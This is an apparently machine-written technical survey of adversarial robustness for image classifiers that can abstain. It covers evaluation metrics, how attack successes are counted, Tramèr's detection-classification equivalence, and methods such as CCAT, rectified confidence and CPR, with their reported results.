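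Suppose a detector always catches half of the attacked images, and the other half have the same distribution of scores as clean images. Its AUC is 0.75. A second detector catches nothing until it rejects 20% of clean images, then catches everything, so its AUC is 0.80. At a clean rejection rate of 1%, the first detector catches just over half of the attacked images despite its lower AUC, while the second catches none.

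Stutz and colleagues leave out the AUC because it includes performance at thresholds that reject a significant share of correctly classified clean images, which they consider unacceptable. They also tried rejecting up to 2% and 5% of correctly classified clean images, but this improved the results only slightly.

The AUC also depends on the attack. In the linear example, the κ = 0 examples have a confidence of 0.50 and the least confident clean image has 0.73, so confidence separates them perfectly and the AUC is 1. If the attack instead finds the most confident mistakes within the budget, the AUC falls to 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

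### Which inputs to count

At a threshold of 0.9, the attacker can make the classifier accept and misclassify two of the five images, those with clean margins of 1 and 2. The classifier rejects the clean versions of both. The attack success rate is therefore 2 out of 5 over all images, and 0 out of 3 over the images the classifier accepts without an attack.

The 0 out of 3 figure measures only whether an attack can spoil an answer that the system would otherwise have given. It leaves out attacks that start with an image the system would have rejected and push it across the rejected band to the other side. An attacker who can choose the starting image has no reason to avoid these cases, so 2 out of 5 is the better figure for a security claim, and the clean rejection rate should be reported with it.

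A third possibility is to divide by successful label changes only. Four are possible within the budget, and two of them can be made confident enough to pass, which gives 2 out of 4. *VisualMontage* (2026), which tests whether sequences of genuine images can mislead vision-language models, avoids this confusion by defining high-confidence attack success as a share of all cases and stating that it is not the share of successful attacks that are confident. If a model accepts a false claim but gives no usable confidence value, the case counts as an attack success but not as a high-confidence one. A model that often omits its confidence can therefore look safer on the high-confidence measure.

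Which images are counted can change a published result considerably. Aldahdooh and colleagues report that SFAD handled 56.0% of all attacked images safely against a high-confidence variant of the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack on CIFAR-10. Among the images that had fooled the original classifier, it caught 40.3%. The higher figure also includes images that had not fooled the original classifier.

Comparing several models is also difficult because each model accepts or detects a different set of inputs. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) compared nine versions of a malware detector in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* For each version, they set thresholds meant to flag 0.5%, 1% and 2% of harmless files by mistake, which is equivalent to matching clean rejection rates, but the versions still detected different malware.

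Suppose one detector catches 100 malicious files and an attacker can disguise 20 of them. Another detector misses those 20 even without a disguise, catches the other 80, and loses none under attack. The attack success rates are 20% and 0%, although both detectors catch the same 80 files under attack. To make the success rates comparable, the researchers attacked only the files that all nine versions detected, which left between 54 and 541 files depending on the month and the threshold.

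The common set makes the attack success rates comparable, but it contains only malware that every version detects. MalGuise, an attack that rewrites a program while preserving what it does, succeeded least often against a version that let through 3.2% of the common set but detected only 31.3% of unaltered malware. The undefended version let through 12.9% and detected 70.3%. The researchers report both measures and recommend a version that let through 5.1% and detected 70.0%.

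Results at different thresholds are harder to compare in this study, because the common set changes with the threshold. For one version trained against PGD, the average success rate of a weak PGD attack fell from 40% to 18% as the permitted false alarm rate rose from 0.5% to 2%. The 18% was measured with a more sensitive detector on a larger and different set of files. The smallest set has only 54 files, so a single file changes the success rate by almost 2 points.

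### Unlimited perturbations

A threshold-aware attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on all five linear-model images at every threshold in the table, so only the distances show whether rejection helped. The mean distance to the nearest accepted mistake is 1.6 without rejection and rises to 1.8 at a threshold of 0.6, 2.7 at 0.9 and 3.9 at 0.99. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting distances for unlimited attacks and success rates for limited ones.

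Large budgets are useful for checking the attack, whether or not the classifier can reject inputs. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the attack's success rate against the budget, up to a budget where it reaches 100%. In the linear example, the unmodified attack with κ at 0 fails this check because it never produces an accepted mistake, however large the budget.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues warn that their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that researchers still have to think about how each defence might fail. For a classifier that can abstain, a sound report states at least:

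- the norm, the budget, and whether the attacker knows the rejection rule and threshold;
- how the researchers chose the threshold, and on which clean inputs;
- the clean rejection rate on separate test inputs, and the accuracy on clean inputs with and without rejection;
- the population and the counting rule, with the raw numbers of correct answers, accepted mistakes and rejections;
- the attack's objective, its steps and restarts, and whether it ran again for each threshold or maximised confidence;
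- the worst result for each input across all attacks;
- results at a few clean rejection rates that a user could accept, with every classifier compared at the same rates;
- margins of error, particularly where few inputs remain;
- accuracy at increasing budgets, up to the point where the attack always succeeds;
- the code and the trained models, so that others can try stronger attacks.

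## How much robustness abstaining adds

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting an altered image is closely tied to labelling it correctly, even though detection sounds much easier. Given a classifier that withstands perturbations up to ε by abstaining, one can build another that always answers and withstands perturbations up to ε/2.

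### From abstaining to always answering

The proof measures failure by the robust error with detection, which lets a classifier reject altered images but not clean ones. The new classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, in two steps:

1. Run the abstaining classifier on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for a point within ε/2 of x̂ that it accepts, and return the label of that point. If there is no such point, return a random label.

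Suppose the attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂, and the new classifier gets x̂ wrong. There are three ways this could happen:

- The abstaining classifier accepts x̂ and mislabels it. Then there is an accepted mistake within ε/2 of x.
- The search finds an accepted point x′ with the wrong label. Since x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, there is an accepted mistake within ε of x.
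- The search finds nothing. But x itself is within ε/2 of x̂, so the abstaining classifier must reject the clean image.

In each case, the abstaining classifier fails on x at a budget of ε, so the new classifier's error at ε/2 is no higher than the abstaining classifier's error at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

In the linear example with a confidence threshold of 0.9, the image at distance 2 has its nearest accepted mistake at 3.10, so the classifier withstands perturbations up to 3. If an attacker moves the image by 1.5, it is then 0.5 from the boundary, and the classifier rejects it. A search within 1.5 of that point reaches at most 1 unit past the boundary, which is still inside the rejected region, so any accepted point it finds has the right label.

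The example also shows where the factor of two comes from. The threshold adds 1.10 to the distance an attacker must cover. The classifier accepts a clean image only if it is more than 1.10 from the boundary, so the new distance is always less than double the original.

For a deep network, the search in step 2 is intractable because the accepted region has a complicated shape. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, had earlier tried a similar search, using gradient descent to replace each input with the nearby point where the model was most confident. They made 9,000 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 images at an l-infinity budget of 0.01, and 352 of these changed the label. The search restored the correct label in 94 of the 352 cases, but it also introduced errors in 27 cases where the attack had left the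 label correct.

Tramèr also proved the converse. If a classifier that always answers withstands attacks of size ε/2, then modifying it to reject any input within ε/2 of a point it labels differently produces a classifier that withstands attacks of size ε. The modified classifier's clean accuracy falls to the original's accuracy under attack at ε/2. This rejection rule is the boundary-distance rule with γ = ε/2.

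The converse suggests how much abstaining could add. Tramèr puts the best CIFAR-10 accuracy without extra training data at about 79% for an l-infinity budget of 4/255. An ideal boundary rule would turn this into 79% at 8/255, if rejecting perturbed images counts as safe. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that the best classifiers without rejection struggle to exceed 67%, even with extra data. On those figures, abstaining could add about 12 points under attack, but clean accuracy would also be only 79%.

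### Checking published claims

Tramèr uses the proof to check whether a detector's results are plausible. If a detector is 75% accurate at some budget, there must be a classifier that is 75% accurate at half that budget, even if it takes far too long to run. This classifier needs more computation but no extra training data. More computation is not known to make classifiers much more robust, and there is evidence that they need more data instead. So if a detector implies a classifier far more robust than the best known, either the detector is a breakthrough or it was tested with weak attacks.

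Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only detection rates, he estimated the total error by adding the clean rejection rate, the share of attacks missed and the error on clean images. This may count some images twice, so the real claims could be stronger. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best known. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector claimed 75% accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied 81% where the best classifier reached 59%.

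Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them. But one MNIST detector had withstood attacks designed to evade it at an l2 budget of 8.9. That budget exceeds the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often substitute that image for the original.

Certified defences, whose accuracy is mathematically guaranteed, closely fit the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because unlimited computation plausibly helps with certification.

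### The cost on clean images

Some limits on ordinary classifiers carry over to those that abstain. For certain artificial tasks, earlier work had proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a high error under attack. By Tramèr's proof, a classifier that abstains faces the same limit at twice the budget. (His text gives half the budget, but the theorem implies twice.)

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves a more direct trade-off for two classes. If the decision boundary stays fixed and the region where the classifier abstains grows, clean error, which counts rejections as mistakes, rises, while the share of attacked inputs that are accepted and misclassified falls. The proof compares the errors before and after the change, which differ only on inputs in the added region, where correct answers on clean inputs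 and mistakes on attacked inputs both become rejections.

This result follows almost directly from the definitions of the two errors. It also requires both kinds of input to occur in the added region. In the five-image example, raising the threshold from zero to 0.6 rejects no clean image and removes no accepted mistake. More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover retraining, which moves the boundary and could improve both errors.

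For one-dimensional inputs, Al Makdah and colleagues also derived a condition for the best abstain region. Widening the region at any edge must remove the same amount of adversarial error per unit of added clean error. If one edge offered a better rate, the designer could widen the region there and narrow it elsewhere.

Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, worked out the best possible trade-off for a different problem. A detector sees n samples, some of which an adversary may have replaced, and must decide which of two known distributions produced them. Abstaining counts as an error only if the adversary was absent.

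Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and an adversary has a 10% chance of getting to replace each toss. After n tosses, the detector picks the 80% coin if at least 60% were heads and the 20% coin if at most 40% were, and otherwise abstains. Without the adversary, the chance that it fails to recognise the 80% coin shrinks roughly as exp(−0.105n). With the adversary, the chance that it mistakes the 20% coin for the 80% coin shrinks roughly as exp(−0.22n). Widening the abstain region to between 30% and 70% lowers the first rate from 0.105 to 0.028 and raises the second from 0.22 to 0.38, so the detector is harder to fool but needs many more tosses to recognise an untouched coin.

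Managoli and colleagues proved that rules of this form are optimal when the adversary gets each sample at random. They also solved two other cases, including one where the adversary chooses which samples to replace. Their results concern a long series of samples, some arbitrarily altered, so they don't give a figure for a single slightly altered image.

### Confidence after adversarial training

The proofs leave open how well a trainable network can do. Wu and colleagues argued that ordinary adversarial training already makes confidence a useful rejection score. Let ρ be the network's average cross-entropy loss when an attacker does their worst within the budget. The share of images that have a wrong answer with confidence p or more within the budget is then at most

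ρ / (−log(1 − p)).

If a wrong class has probability p, the correct class has at most 1 − p, so the loss on that image is at least −log(1 − p). If the average loss is at most ρ, the share of images with a loss that high is at most ρ / (−log(1 − p)). With ρ at 0.5, this bound is 72% for p = 0.5, 22% for p = 0.9 and 11% for p = 0.99. Training that lowers the worst-case loss therefore limits confident mistakes much more than less confident ones.

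Wu and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues had trained with a perturbation budget of about 0.03. They started with 1,000 images that the network labelled correctly and used an attack that maximised the confidence of each wrong class.

| Budget | Threshold | Mistakes without rejection | Accepted mistakes | Clean images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
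| 0.01 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.03 | 0.9 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

The 0.9 threshold removes four-fifths of the mistakes at the smaller budget but only about a seventh at the larger one, while rejecting a tenth of the clean images. For a network without adversarial training, attacks with a budget of 0.01 could still cause accepted mistakes on 98.9% of the images, even with a threshold of 0.99. Adversarial training therefore makes confidence more informative, but mostly for perturbations well below the budget used in training. Wu and colleagues write that the network "loses control" near 0.03, and they suggest training it to give confident answers only close to each image and to have low confidence further out.

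### Confidence that fades with distance

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the method that Stutz and colleagues used for their low-confidence network, does something similar. Ordinary adversarial training asks for the correct label with full confidence everywhere within the budget, and nothing tells the network what to do beyond it. For K classes, CCAT's target instead fades to a uniform distribution:

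λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ.

Here ρ, which is unrelated to Wu and colleagues' loss, controls how fast the target probability for the correct label falls as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues set it to 10. With ten classes, the target probability is then 1 on a clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and 0.10 at half of it. Each batch is half clean images and half images from their confidence-maximising attack. They hope the network's confidence will stay low beyond the budget and for other kinds of perturbation, so that a threshold can reject those images.

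Stutz and colleagues also show that CCAT can avoid a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. If two points exactly ε apart belong to different classes, ordinary training trains the model to predict both classes confidently at the same point, so at best the model gets the rarer class wrong. CCAT can label both points correctly if its target fades enough by that distance.

Both kinds of network were trained on l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.03. The table gives their confidence-thresholded errors over all attacks, with the threshold set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

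| Attack and budget | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| l-infinity, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| l2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| l0, 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT does worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used to train both, but far better against the l2 and l0 attacks that neither was trained on. Its error on clean images without rejection was also lower, at 10.1% compared with 16.6%.

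Tramèr's check suggests that the l2 result is plausible on CIFAR-10 but doubtful on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figure implies a classifier that is right on somewhat under half of the images at a distance of 1, which is consistent with the best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison, which reached 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35. On MNIST, CCAT's error was only 0.3% at an l2 budget of 3. Even with the rejected clean images added to that error, this implies a classifier with about 98% accuracy at 1.5. The DDN-trained MNIST network had at most 87.2% at that distance, so the attacks on CCAT probably missed many mistakes.

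### Correcting the confidence

Pang and colleagues start from an ideal score they call true confidence, which is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Nobody can compute it in practice. If the network's ordinary confidence is above one-half, true confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. On a right answer the two scores are equal, so true confidence is also above one-half. On a wrong answer, the wrong class has more than half of the probability, so the correct class has less than half.

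Their method trains a small extra network to estimate a correction factor A between 0 and 1, and uses

rectified confidence = confidence × A.

The ideal A is the correct label's probability divided by the confidence. For the original cat photograph it is 1, so the rectified confidence stays at 0.84. The network labels the altered image dog with a confidence of 0.86 and assigns cat a probability of 0.12, so the ideal A is 0.14 and the rectified confidence is 0.12.

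The separation still holds when A has small errors. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the ordinary confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), rectified confidence is above one-half for every right answer and below it for every wrong one. With ξ at 0.1, the ordinary confidence must exceed 0.53. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that A will be this accurate on an attacked image, and checking would require the correct label. An attacker can also try to fool the extra network. Pang and colleagues compare learning A to that accuracy with learning to tell 20 classes apart, and acknowledge that only about half of the attacked images can benefit from the guarantee.

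The measured gains are small. In a test on CIFAR-10, thresholds were set to reject at most 5% of correctly labelled inputs. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, an adversarially trained network was 57.3% accurate on accepted images using ordinary confidence and 58.2% using rectified confidence. Against a shorter PGD attack, true confidence would have raised accuracy on accepted images to 88.8%, compared with 57.2% for ordinary confidence, which leaves much room for improvement.

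Pang and colleagues also adapted the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack to raise the rectified confidence as well as change the label. The l2 distance required rose from 0.87 to 3.28, compared with a rise from 0.84 to 2.70 for SelectiveNet. The attack counted as successful only if the rejection score exceeded the median for the training images, a threshold that would reject half of the training set. At a 5% clean rejection rate, an attacker would need a much smaller distance.

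Some earlier methods did badly in the same comparison. An attack that tried every wrong class separately cut CCAT's accuracy among accepted images from 51.7% under ordinary PGD to 34.2%. ATRO, Kato and colleagues' method for training a classifier and a rejection rule together, fell to 32.5%, and CARL fell to 46.2%. A plain confidence threshold on a network trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, kept 53.7%.

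### Rejecting unstable labels

Chen and colleagues' defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), rejects an input if a PGD search finds a nearby point that the model labels differently. Laidlaw and Feizi's boundary-distance rule does the same. On CIFAR-10, CPR's search takes ten steps within a radius of 0.0055, about 1.4 brightness levels.

For two classes, they proved how such a rule affects the robust error R(α), which counts rejections as errors up to a fraction α of the budget. If the rule rejects everything within δε of the boundary, R(α) is at most the original classifier's error at a budget of

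max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε).

Setting α to 0 and δ to 1/2 gives ε/2, the same as Tramèr's converse. For the five linear-model images, with a budget of 2.5 and δ = 1/4, the error is 60% at α = 0.5 and 100% at α = 1, compared with 80% without rejection. The rule lowers the error if rejecting heavily altered images is acceptable and raises it otherwise.

Chen and colleagues attacked CPR and several earlier methods with a collection of attacks designed for each. The table gives the error at α = 0, with thresholds that rejected about 1% of correctly labelled clean images on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets.

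| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 8.4% | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| CCAT | 16.8% | 54.7% | 72.3% |
| Rectified confidence | 8.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 3.9% | 44.2% | 43.3% |

Neither CCAT nor rectified confidence beats a plain confidence threshold here, although CCAT led by 17 points on SVHN in its own evaluation. CCAT's error on SVHN and CIFAR-10 rises to 100% if rejecting perturbations of up to a twentieth of the budget also counts as an error. These perturbations are smaller than half a brightness level, but CCAT's training target has already fallen to 0.64 at a twentieth of the budget. CPR's error changes by no more than a tenth of a point under the same rule.

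CPR's 7-point advantage on CIFAR-10 easily passes Tramèr's check, since it implies only 57% accuracy at 4/255. But CPR's true error may be higher than the measured 43.3%, because an attack has to work through the PGD search inside the defence. That search has no usable gradient, so Chen and colleagues had to approximate one. A plain confidence threshold is much easier to attack, so its measured error of 50.0% is probably closer to its true error.

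### New protection or missed attacks

One reading of these results is that abstaining protects against attacks that training didn't cover, because a network can learn to assign low confidence to unfamiliar inputs even when it can't label them correctly. The best support comes from MNIST, where Chen and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from the 0.3 used in training to 0.4. Ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold then failed on every image, while CCAT's error was 24.5% and CPR's was 9.6%.

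The other reading is that the gains shrink as the attacks improve. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, doubling the budget left CCAT with errors above 90%, slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training. Pang and colleagues found no advantage for CCAT at the usual l2 budget of 0.5. Its accuracy among accepted images was 67.1%, against 69.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues had used a budget four times as large, at which the ordinary network failed almost completely. Neither later paper repeats that test with stronger attacks, so the gap between 29.0% and 99.4% on SVHN has had less scrutiny than the l-infinity results. On current evidence, the second reading fits colour images better, and the first has reasonable support only on MNIST.

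The July 2026 benchmark *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six existing adversarial training methods as classifiers that may abstain. It found that methods with higher accuracy under attack were not reliably better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. To keep the error among accepted CIFAR-10 images at 5% under AutoAttack, three strong methods could answer on only 18% to 26% of the images.

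Even these results may be too favourable, because AutoAttack tries to change the label and doesn't try to get the image accepted. Sournac and colleagues summarise each ranking by an area G, which averages the share of all images that are accepted mistakes over every coverage. With e for the error rate, G relates to the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by

G = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUC).

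For ordinary adversarial training, their figures imply an AUC of about 0.87 on clean images and 0.97 under AutoAttack, so confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones better under attack than without one. Pang and colleagues' results suggest this is because AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so the network's right answers come from untouched images, which tend to have high confidence. Pang and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 48.6% under AutoAttack and 84.3% among accepted images, a far larger gain from rejection than under PGD.

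Sournac and colleagues propose evidential adversarial training, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class and learns to keep it stable under attack. Averaged over clean and attacked images, it raised accuracy from 70.3% for the best existing trade-off to 71.8% and lowered G from 7.7% to 6.5%. The main tests again use AutoAttack and PGD, neither of which is designed to avoid rejection. The verifier from Vashagh and Razavi-Far was tested against attacks designed to avoid rejection, and the l2 attack usually got past it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.
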